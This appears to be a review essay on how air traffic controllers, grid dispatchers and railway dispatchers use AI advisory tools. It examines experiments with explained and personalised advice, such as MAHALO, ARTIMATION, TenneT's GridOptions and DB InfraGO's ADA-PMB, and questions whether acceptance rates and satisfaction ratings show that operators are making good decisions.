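Acceptance rates can't distinguish these cases. A team could compare each rejected advisory with what the operator did instead, on separation, delay and time spent. If the operators' actions are usually better, the agent needs improvement. If they are equally safe but take a minute each, the agent could offer a range of acceptable headings instead of one. Borst and colleagues suggest tailoring advice more closely to each operator's preferences, although these are hard to match if a person reacts differently to the same situation on different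 days.

### Showing the agent's limits as well

Controllers might override good advice less often if they knew why the agent chose it. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Berning (2021) added the agent's limits to the Travel Space Representation. This Delft display shows where an intermediate waypoint can safely be placed. The agent divides the sector into square cells and finds those the aircraft can reach. It removes cells that would cause a conflict or too much delay, then picks either the shortest route or the one with the widest separation. The new display coloured the cells to show which were blocked, which would cause too much delay and which were possible, and how good each possible cell was.

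Ten students and staff examined still pictures of traffic, with up to seven and a half minutes for each. They answered the same questions at four levels of detail. For example, they had to say why the agent had not considered a certain point and which setting would have to change to make another point possible. With more detail, their answers became more accurate and they became more confident.

Participants always saw the least detail first and the most detail last, so some of the improvement may have come from attempting each question several times. Berning also compared two ways of adding detail. People identified the agent's strategy sooner when the display started with the possible routes and their costs, and predicted the effect of a changed setting sooner when it started with the agent's settings. This is roughly what one would expect, since the relevant information came first in each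 case.

None of the questions tested whether participants understood the traffic as a whole. Berning observed that they concentrated on the agent rather than the overall situation. In live control, a controller who did the same could understand an advisory perfectly but miss a new conflict elsewhere.

Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, tested another Delft concept with 15 active controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic. The controllers could follow the agent's plans and reasoning from its visual explanations, again with traffic that did not move. Their ratings of the display correlated with their general attitudes to new technology. A favourable rating may therefore reflect these attitudes as much as the design, so it would make sense to measure them before the test.

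### Comparing new displays with today's

*Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) did include a conventional display. Its 45 participants were students in Sweden with no knowledge of air traffic control. Each used a simplified version of a current controller's screen and one of two new displays. The new displays placed conflicts on a circular chart of time and altitude, and marked the headings and climb rates that would resolve them.

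In the first part, the students answered ten questions about conflicts. With one new display, the median time fell from 457 to 289 seconds and the median number of errors from five to 1.5. With the other, the median time fell from 498 to 265 seconds and the median number of errors from four to one. In the second part, they resolved conflicts in simulated traffic and finished sooner with the new displays. Twelve students tried to move on from the conventional screen before resolving the least urgent conflict, but none of them tried to skip a conflict on the new display. Reported workload did not differ significantly.

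The conventional screen was better for seeing how two aircraft were approaching each other, for instance head-on or one behind the other. It showed their relative positions directly, while users of the new displays had to work them out from separate symbols. A display can therefore make solutions easier to find but the situation harder to picture, and an operator checking an unexpected advisory needs to do both.

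The researchers excluded seven students who were unusually slow. Excluding outliers is common, but people who struggle with a display are important in a safety test. The students also solved the conflicts without an agent, so the study can't show whether they would have caught wrong advice.

### What people keep when the display is gone

An operator may also have to manage without the display, for example after recognising that its data are wrong. Christoffersen and colleagues had students run a simulated process with an ecological display for six months. The students gained skill and knowledge, but some learned only to respond to the shapes on the screen and came to depend on the display.

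*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) reports a shorter test with 16 aerospace students. All learned five rules for resolving conflicts, such as turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half also trained with the solution space diagram, which shows why the rules work. On the second day, after a short recap, everyone used an ordinary radar display without the diagram. In some of the final scenarios, a third aircraft made the usual rule unsuitable.

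Borst and colleagues analysed data from 14 students after excluding one from each group. All 14 kept the aircraft safely apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in recognising or resolving conflicts. Those who had trained with the diagram added less distance to the flights in four of the five kinds of conflict. Their spoken comments suggested that they also reasoned more about the consequences of their actions. In one scenario that required breaking the rule, one of the seven students who had trained with the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with three of the seven who had trained without it.

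That last difference is far too small to rely on, and two days of training can't show what happens over years. But the students did not seem to become dependent on the diagram. The diagram may be worth using in training even if a company isn't ready to put it on the operational screen, with occasional exercises in which it is wrong or missing.

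## Testing explained and personalised advice with air traffic controllers

Most participants in the tests of ecological displays were students, but several European projects have shown an agent's advice to professional air traffic controllers. These projects tried two ways of making the advice easier to work with. One was to explain it. The other was to increase its strategic conformance, the degree to which an agent's solution matches how the operator would have solved the problem.

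A controller may not need an explanation for advice to turn the same aircraft in the same direction as they would have. Nobody in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews thought an explanation necessary for advice they agreed with. But strategic conformance concerns only the solution, not the reasoning behind it. An agent may turn aircraft A behind aircraft B because that was the solution in most of its training examples, while the controller does it because A is slower. They will then disagree in cases where A is faster.

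### Replays of controllers' own solutions

The MUFASA project recorded how 16 controllers solved conflicts, then disguised the recordings and played them back as advisories from an automated system. The controllers didn't know that some of the advice was their own. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that controllers accepted these replays more often than other advisories, agreed with them more and responded faster.

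No AI model can imitate a controller better than a recording can, so MUFASA indicates the most that personalisation might achieve. It doesn't show that anyone can build an agent that imitates this well. A replay also repeats any mistakes the controller made the first time, and the controller may well accept them again, so an agent that only copies its user can't act as an independent check.

### How MAHALO personalised its advice

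The MAHALO project, whose three display conditions were described earlier, varied personalisation and explanation in the same experiment. Westin and colleagues ran it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed 32 of them, excluding two because of faulty data. The 18 controllers in the Italian sample averaged 21 years of experience, and the 14 in the Swedish sample averaged 16.5.

In the first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand (six traffic scenarios, six times each). Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude on course to meet at the same point. Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back to supervise an agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. The advice came from three sources:

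- Personal advice followed patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. It processed an image of the solution space diagram and chose an aircraft and a size of turn, usually within a five-degree band.
- Optimised advice used no data from controllers. The algorithm treated other aircraft as if they repelled the aircraft and its destination as if it attracted it. A Q-learning agent adjusted how much distance to keep and how early to act, with the aim of avoiding losses of separation and long detours.

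The display showed the line alone, the line with the solution space diagram, or both plus text giving the intended separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two conflicts, one with tracks crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, reverse the turn or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Only the controllers in Sweden could reject the advice and move the other aircraft. After each response the simulation paused, and the controller rated the advice.

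### Different winners in Italy and Sweden

The source of the advice affected how much controllers agreed with it, but the order changed between sites and conflicts:

| | Tracks crossing at 68 degrees | Tracks crossing at 134 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised above personal and group | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |

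The controllers' changes to the advice varied in a similar way. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian participants changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles and in the personal advice by 1.62. Participants in Sweden changed it by an average of 2.02 miles in the optimised advice and 0.70 in the personal advice for the same conflict, though the pairwise differences in the Swedish results were not significant.

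The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected more favourable responses with more information, but responses tended to be less favourable. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the display showed more information, while agreement with group advice rose.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. With 18 controllers, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the controllers' individual differences, or about 0.8 times with 14 controllers. There was also little room for improvement. In Sweden, at least half of the ratings for understanding personal advice were already 5 or 6 out of 6 when controllers saw only the line. Each controller also met the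 same conflict nine times, so they probably needed less help understanding it each time.

### The separation each controller prefers

Westin and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how far apart each controller likes to keep aircraft. The optimised advice aimed for separations of 6.6 and 7.7 miles in the two Italian conflicts but 10.7 and 10.5 in the Swedish ones, because the researchers had given the algorithm different options. It also arrived about 20 seconds into the Italian scenarios and 96 to 114 seconds into the Swedish ones. These differences could account for much of the change in the optimised advice's ratings between the two sites.

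The researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the fullest display, the median change to the advised separation was zero for the closer group and 2.57 miles for the other. In Sweden, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

An explanation could then reduce agreement, as in the earlier crossing example. An agent advises aircraft A to turn 20 degrees right, which gives 6.9 miles of separation. A controller who prefers 9 miles would turn A about 26 degrees. If the display shows only a line, the advice looks like an ordinary turn in the right direction. If it also shows the text "6.9 miles", the controller notices the difference and turns A further. The explanation has helped the controller judge the advice, but measured agreement is lower.

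The 68-degree conflict in Italy gives some support for this. When they saw only the line, controllers whose preferences differed from the optimised advice agreed with it more than those whose preferences matched it. With the text, those whose preferences matched agreed more, although this second difference was not significant (p = 0.094).

The researchers formed the groups after noticing a pattern in the data, so the account needs a new test. They compared the groups on seven measures for each of three displays in four conflicts, which made 84 comparisons. About four would be significant by chance alone. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer group. But the measures overlap, since a controller who dislikes an advisory will tend to rate it low on several scales and also change it. Controllers who normally leave a different distance can also be expected to alter the advice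 to restore their usual distance.

A design team could use this finding without modelling each controller, by letting controllers set their preferred separation within safe limits and having the agent optimise the rest. Westin and colleagues identify the separation margin as the most promising setting to make adjustable.

### How personal was the personal advice?

The personal models were the weakest part of the experiment. Each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, about two for each of the 16 turn categories, and the neural networks couldn't learn reliably from so few. The researchers instead built each controller's advice from patterns in six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers solved it almost identically every time, but most varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn and the separation.

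In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, when the display showed only the line, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. So, at least in that case, MAHALO did not test what happens when an agent's advice matches the controller's preferences.

An earlier experiment cited by Westin and colleagues suggests that personal models are possible. Using data from 12 novices, it found that networks trained on one person predicted that person's solutions better than networks trained on the whole group, and that they worked best for consistent people. The later JARVIS project tested a more modest method, with one tool proposing solutions and another ranking them by controllers' preferences. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, describes a three-day trial in which experienced controllers compared a ranking based on expert judgement with one produced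 by AI. Ranking workable solutions may need less data than generating them, and the tool that proposes the solutions is still the one that has to ensure they are safe.

The MAHALO team's guidelines go beyond what its data support. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that personalised advice with little explanation brings the most benefit, and that an agent needs no transparency as long as it does the right thing, but a controller has to be able to check whether it does. They also say that advice based on group preferences does not increase agreement, although it did significantly better than optimised advice in the 134-degree conflict in Sweden. Their recommendation to concentrate explanations on cases where the controller and the agent disagree is easier to defend, because in those cases someone has to change their mind or overrule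 the agent.

Advice can also create work that an explanation doesn't remove. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* points out that a controller who receives an advisory has to make their own plan, process the advisory and compare the two. MAHALO's agent always turned one aircraft, but some controllers preferred to turn both slightly, so adjusting a single heading could not have given them their usual solution.

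### ARTIMATION and the plain solution

The ARTIMATION project explained advice from a genetic algorithm. Each candidate solution is a set of flight paths for all the aircraft in a conflict. The algorithm scores the candidates on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many turns they need. It keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.

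Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of presenting the result:

- The "black box" showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The heat map added green and red areas for the safe and conflicting paths the algorithm had explored. It also showed how long each aircraft could wait before turning.
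- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who delayed.

The 21 participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one presentation for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would give and answered questions. Each presentation appeared with three conflicts, the first of which was for practice. The main ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), were as follows:

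| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was proposed (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was proposed (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I want to work with it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

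These figures probably come from nine experts rather than all 21 participants, because almost every average is a whole number of ninths. The scores for future use also match the paper's description of the experts, who were neutral about the black box and did not want the other two, while students were more positive. The abstract reports 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section reports 11 experts and 10 students. The methods section's split fits the reported interviews and matches the one in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023).

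The written results partly differ from the table. They give ratings for experts' understanding of how the advice arose of 4.0 for the black box, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, with no significant difference. On either set of figures, the extra information did not help experts understand the reason for the advice. CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* says the project's prototype increased users' understanding, but these ratings don't support that.

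In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The experts' brain signals, which the researchers used as a sign of acceptance, suggested greater acceptance of the storyboard, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

ARTIMATION's "black box" presentation explained more than its name suggests. It gave the smallest distance between the aircraft, which MAHALO's controllers saw only in the most detailed display. ARTIMATION therefore compared a short explanation with longer ones. The longer explanations could also hide parts of the radar picture.

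The longer explanations also left out a reason that mattered to the experts. Some experts preferred to move several aircraft a little, so that no single flight bore the whole penalty, while the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. They were unsure which criteria it used. A sentence such as "This solution needs two instructions, yours needs four" would have revealed the difference, which a map of safe paths could not show.

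Some students doubted their own solution when the agent proposed another. Experts tended to use their own solution as the benchmark, and one controller was reluctant to accept someone else's because they feared they couldn't recover if it went wrong. Students may therefore be the wrong participants for testing whether an explanation leads to too much or too little trust, at least if the system is meant for experts.

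ARTIMATION also studied a tool that predicts take-off delays and how they spread, with attribution plots that show which inputs influenced a prediction. CORDIS reports an offline test with nine participants. Predicting delays leaves more time to read a chart than resolving a conflict does.

### When TAPAS users wanted explanations

In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report how the TAPAS project compared two tasks with different timescales. One agent plans traffic flows a day ahead, and the other resolves conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. Operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation provider, tried each in three-day simulations.

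In the flow tool, software agents, each representing a flight, repeatedly chose whether to add up to ten minutes of delay on the ground. A decision tree imitated their choices and supplied arguments for and against each one. The users thought the explanations were appropriate but too detailed for daily work, especially the record of how the algorithm reached its solution. They expected that detail to be useful for training and certification, but for operations they wanted to see the effect on each sector and totals such as the delay saved.

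They also trusted an existing algorithm, CASA, which allocates delays without explaining them, because it works. Long experience with a reliable system can replace some explanation, but users don't yet have that experience with a new agent. Valle and colleagues add that one bad failure can quickly destroy trust built over a long time.

The conflict tool displayed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the predicted separation and a ranked list of instructions. Controllers wanted to see only one solution by default, with others on request, and to know when the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict, even when they disagreed with it. Most said that more information would not have changed their understanding.

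Valle and colleagues conclude that users want explanations while learning how an agent works, but consult them less once they understand its approach and, during operations, would rather see the effects of a proposed action. This is plausible, but the conflict tool had no separate explanation component, so the controllers who said they needed no more explanation had nothing to compare the tool with. The evidence comes from questionnaires, observation and discussion.

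In TAPAS, the researchers made the conflict agent malfunction while it was acting on its own, and in every such run the controller noticed and took over. Valle and colleagues attribute this to the controllers' training. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would weaken the skills they had used to do this.

### Two comparisons outside air traffic control

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, and automation either offered to take over a task or took it over without their approval. In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in.

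Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, but their individual measures don't all agree. Averaged over both ways of handing over tasks, the results were:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Understanding of the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
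| Predicting what will happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The panel seems to have helped aviators look ahead but weakened their understanding of the present. That doesn't justify Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to hide the panel by default. Letting aviators decide whether to hand over a task more clearly improved their understanding of the situation (0.84 compared with 0.64). The panel explained when automation would step in, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people can judge an agent's advice.

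For a second comparison, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested different types of explanation in a moving simulation. It measured performance separately from workload, trust, situation awareness and preference, which matters because people may perform best with an explanation they don't like. In a related trial on diagnosing spacecraft faults, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, advanced explanations improved performance particularly when the diagnosis was uncertain. MAHALO's two-aircraft conflicts, by contrast, were far less puzzling to experienced controllers.

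### Why more explanation did not bring more agreement

Controllers may not need explanations in the cases MAHALO tested. Most of ARTIMATION's participants considered AI advice unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft, and explaining unnecessary advice can add little. They thought advice would be more useful with three or more aircraft, but controllers then have even less time for a heat map or storyboard. The results therefore support a short explanation for experienced controllers under time pressure. They don't show that the same controllers could do without the predicted separation, or that a flow manager with several hours wouldn't benefit from a fuller explanation.

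The projects may also have chosen poor explanations. MAHALO's text gave the separation the agent was aiming for, but a controller who prefers 9 miles needs to know why 6.9 miles would be better. Westin and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as the next step. ARTIMATION's controllers needed to know why the algorithm moved so few aircraft. Neither experiment can show whether such contrastive explanations would have worked.

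The choice of measure is a more basic problem. According to CORDIS, a transparent display should lower agreement if the advice is poor. A fall in acceptance is therefore good if controllers are rejecting more unsafe advisories, but bad if they are rejecting more sound ones. MAHALO and ARTIMATION compared advice that was meant to work, so their ratings can't distinguish these outcomes.

Satisfaction is no better as a measure. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of an assistant that teaches chess, argues that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of the explanations' quality. ARTIMATION's experts, by contrast, disliked the longer explanations. Neither rating shows whether people made better decisions.

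The objection to using acceptance as a measure holds even if the explanations were also poor or unnecessary. But it doesn't make MAHALO's result a success, because the choice between an advisory that leaves 6.9 miles of separation and one that leaves 9 is a matter of preference as long as both are safe. A follow-up study could first set the agent to each controller's preferred separation, so that preference no longer causes most of the rejections. Controllers would then receive both sound and unsafe advice in three versions: the heading alone, the heading with the predicted separation, and both with a comparison to the controller's own solution. The comparison would justify the extra reading time if controllers who saw it rejected more of the unsafe advice without rejecting more of the sound advice or answering too late.

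## Introducing and testing AI assistants in grid and railway control rooms

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives grid dispatchers or railway traffic managers both sound and unsafe advice in several versions. Companies in these industries have instead built early assistants, put a few into working control rooms and studied how well they fit the job.

### RTE's plan for a single interface

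In 2020, researchers at the French grid company RTE proposed an AI assistant for dispatchers, who worked with dozens of screens. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* argues that this "supervise everything" approach can't cope with a more variable grid, because dispatchers have to link the information and set priorities themselves.

The proposed replacement, called hypervision, is one screen organised by task. Each task describes a problem, such as an overloaded line, and gives its priority, the time left to deal with it, and the available actions with their expected effects. Dispatchers can create tasks and share them with colleagues. They can also reorder tasks, which is necessary because the software may rank problems badly.

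An example in the proposal shows how hard the ranking is. At 7:00, the forecast shows that a fault in one area around 9:00 would overload some lines, with three remedies available. A fault in another area around 8:30 would also cause overloads, but the only remedy has to start in advance, and the dispatcher has a couple of minutes to decide. The second problem is more urgent, but its forecast may be wrong. The first may disappear before anyone has to act.

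The researchers recommended starting with routine, time-consuming tasks, so that dispatchers could build trust where mistakes matter less. They also warned that persuasive AI recommendations could gradually erode dispatchers' expertise. The proposal was a design for future work, and there was no finished assistant to test.

### Alarms from an agent that may fail

RTE then worked with other institutes on the narrower question of when an agent should call for help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents ran a simulated grid. An agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions, and had to identify which of three areas had the problem.

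To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget", which stood for the operator's limited attention. An alarm cost one point. The budget could hold at most three points and refilled at 1.5 points a day, so an agent that sent three alarms in a row had to wait 16 hours for the next. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which would give a dispatcher time to study the problem:

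score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. An agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and received the full 100 for avoiding a blackout.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Both agents were poor at locating the trouble. The published scores fit a version of the scoring formula with the timing term squared, which would mean that only one of the nine best alarms named the right area, compared with an average of three for random guessing.

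A dispatcher would also have received many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. The winning agent raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 83 over the 132 days it kept the grid running, and gave useful warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms probably marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but a dispatcher who had to investigate 16 alarms for each useful one might well stop taking them seriously.

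Marot and colleagues also found that a capable agent's failures are harder to predict. They tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when the agent searched for remedies. Simulating further line losses raised the figures to 21 and 13. An overload is a good predictor of a blackout if nobody acts, but a capable agent fixes many overloads and fails for less obvious reasons. Dispatchers therefore can't tell from the line loadings alone when such an agent needs help.

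No dispatchers took part, so the competition did not test whether they would act on the alarms in time. Marot and colleagues conclude that even the winning agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT chose a task with more time to decide. Its GridOptions tool proposes topology actions for the following day, and operators review them the evening before. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many solar parks want to connect. The tool can take about an hour to compute its advice, in five steps:

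1. It calculates the line flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations throughout the day, including those needed to check the N-1 rule. Simplified equations make this fast enough.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within the limits for longest, so that operators don't have to switch every hour.
3. It combines these into strategies for the whole day. Heavy loading and frequent switching both count as costs, and the tool varies their weights to produce different strategies.
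4. It groups similar strategies and selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It checks the selected strategies with the full simulator that TenneT uses in operations.

The tool searches for a strategy using known criteria, so it avoids the main difficulty of explaining a trained neural network. If an operator asks why the tool selected a strategy, the costs and their weights explain the choice.

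A table compares the strategies hour by hour. It shows the highest line loading in normal operation and after the worst fault, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open busbar couplers (the switches that join a substation's busbars). Yellow and red mark high loadings. From the table, the operator can open the detailed flows and a drawing of the switches in each substation.

Simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. But a new set of strategies every day would have taken too long to compute and overloaded the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The first deployment therefore tested the same shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast. TenneT planned to update the list periodically, for example once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators.

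With the fixed list, much of the explaining happens when nobody has to make a decision, which should suit operators who want brief explanations during live work. But the list may not contain the best strategy for an unusual day, when operators probably need help most.

Eight senior operators use the tool. TenneT's publications don't report how often the operators consult it or carry out its strategies, so it is unclear how much it has changed their decisions.

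### The 2025 evaluation with TenneT's operators

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in the control room with all eight users. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, then worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers noted whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed.

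Three of the eight then took part in a second session, where the researchers recorded them doing a few broader tasks in their own way. Afterwards the participants rated the workload and the tool's usability. The researchers had picked two for their excellent results in the first session and the third for weaker results, to see whether unfamiliarity with the tool made a difference.

The researchers also used the recordings for two new measures based on the Joint Control Framework, which places perceptions, decisions and actions on a timeline. They divided the work into 20 steps: four to open the tool and choose the data, six to find the congestion and ten to solve it. To solve the congestion, for example, the operator compares strategies, picks the best, checks the loading of individual lines and opens the substation drawing. "Design accuracy" measures how closely the operators' steps matched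 those the designers expected, and "consistency across users" measures how similar the operators' steps were to one another.

| Measure | Average score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

In the first session, four operators completed every task without help. Two only asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential. They differed on how much transparency they needed. The tool's integration received the lowest usability ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5.

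Operators followed the expected steps, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. This saves time when the shortlist is fixed, but if the list changes, an operator working from memory could miss a new switching action.

The workload rating of zero is probably due more to the test than to the tool. The tasks were short, and two of the three operators who rated them were among the best at using the tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ under stress or a high workload.

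They also note that the AI never gave poorer advice during the test, so operators who trusted it blindly could have scored as well as those who checked it carefully. The recordings show that operators reached the step of choosing the best strategy, but the evaluation did not measure how good their choices were. The evaluation is good evidence that TenneT's current users can navigate the tool, but whether they would notice a strategy based on a wrongly recorded breaker is still unknown.

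### Letting operators steer the search

In a later study at TenneT, Koster and colleagues concluded that GridOptions still communicates in only one direction. It gives operators options, but they can't tell it what they know and have it search again. The researchers held two sessions in the control room, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud about their decisions. They found that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, while the time to decide runs out. They therefore designed a different way of working for each timeframe:

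| Timeframe | What the operator does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real time, after an outage | Limits the search, for example to one region and five minutes | Quickly computes options, from which the operator picks one plan |
| Same day | Fixes the parts of a plan that work and asks for more | Searches for further actions to add if congestion remains |
| Day ahead | Picks forecasts that disagree and looks for a plan that suits both | Tests the plans for one forecast against the other |

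The redesigned screen keeps the congestion timeline at the top. The middle panel shows the strategies the operator has pinned and the effect of each layer of a plan. The bottom panel tracks the searches the operator has requested, because repeated searches can soon produce more reports than the operator can remember.

Operators who can restrict the search may limit it to solutions they already know and miss the unfamiliar ones that make the tool valuable. Showing the best unrestricted option beside the restricted ones would let operators see what they give up with each restriction. Koster and colleagues produced a prototype of the interface but did not report testing it with operators.

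### InteractiveAI and AINETUS

The AI4REALNET project is building a more general assistant. According to Bessa, its operator interface, InteractiveAI, has a live, zoomable view of the grid, a timeline of events, risk notifications, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. The wider open-source package, AINETUS, connects this interface to a simulated grid and to the agents.

Most of the agents in AINETUS learn by reinforcement learning. AINETUS also includes uncertainty estimates, a dashboard for explanations, a fast neural network for calculating power flows, and a function that predicts when an agent will fail, which is based on the same idea as RTE's alarms. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the two use cases behind AINETUS is to move the assistant from simulation to a real grid, where it should alert the operator if limited data prevent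 it from acting on its own.

The package is now available under LF Energy, so a design team can download it and test it with its own operators. It is a research and development platform, and there is no published evidence that any control room uses it daily. Bessa lists RTE and TenneT as members of the package's community, and it could reach real control rooms through them.

AI4REALNET is also developing an interactive tool for dividing airspace into sectors. According to CORDIS, the tool uses an evolutionary algorithm, broadly like ARTIMATION's, and is meant to give the user transparency and control. The project's report for the year to September 2025 gives no results from tests with supervisors or controllers.

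### A pilot with one participant

A 2022 American pilot measured some things the TenneT evaluation did not, including the quality of the final decision. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports how one expert used ACAT, a prototype that recommends how to handle overloads or voltage problems that losing a line or transformer would cause. The test took place in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

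Over three part-day sessions, the participant solved seven scenarios with ACAT and the same seven without it, using a paper operations manual both times. The researchers measured completion time, how much the participant changed the grid and any limits still broken at the end. They also recorded the participant's heart signal and asked about trust and workload after each trial.

In five scenarios, the participant rated ACAT lower than the manual on every aspect of trust. Average ratings ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. Workload ratings hardly differed, although the heart signal suggested more mental effort with ACAT in several scenarios. The participant said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

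One simple cause was that ACAT identified substations by number, while operators know them by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. Another was that it too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off any customers, a small example of an expert rejecting poor advice, although the researchers had not planned to test this.

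Two scenarios show why a team shouldn't rely on ratings alone. In one, the participant took almost twice as long with ACAT and trusted it less than the manual, but solved the problem by changing the grid about half as much as on the first attempt without it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because a repeat without ACAT also needed less change. In the other, the participant found a complete solution in the study simulator with ACAT's help, then carried out a shorter version on the simulated real grid, confident that it would be enough. The shorter version left some limits broken, which a team would have missed if it had tested only in the study simulator.

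With only one participant, the pilot could reveal faults such as the problem with the substation numbers, but not how other operators would respond. It is most useful as an example of how to combine measures, and a team could repeat it with more people at modest cost.

### Railway dispatching

DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, uses a dispatching assistant in live operation. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists six pilot areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The assistant recommends changes to the order, track or line of trains, usually for the next 20 minutes. The dispatcher sees which trains are involved, where, and how much time is left to act. Dispatchers can give anonymous feedback with a thumbs up or down.

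ADA-PMB uses mathematical optimisation to minimise delay at scheduled stops, weighted by the trains' priorities. DB InfraGO decided against letting a machine-learning system choose the recommendations, partly because it must not favour one train company over another, and impartiality would be hard to prove with a system whose reasons nobody can inspect. ADA-PMB has 60 seconds to find a solution, and discards any that it can't prove to be within 10% of the best possible. If it keeps a plan with 100 minutes of weighted delay, for example, no other plan in the model can have less than 90.

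Machine learning only gives the optimiser hints about where to search. A bad hint may slow the search, but it can't make a poor plan pass the 10% test. Other teams could use the same arrangement to benefit from a neural network without having to explain its output to the operator.

The proof covers only what is in the model. ADA-PMB doesn't consider whether two trains need the same crew or carriages, partly because the data are unavailable. A dispatcher who knows that a driver is due on another train may have a good reason to reject a plan that is mathematically close to optimal.

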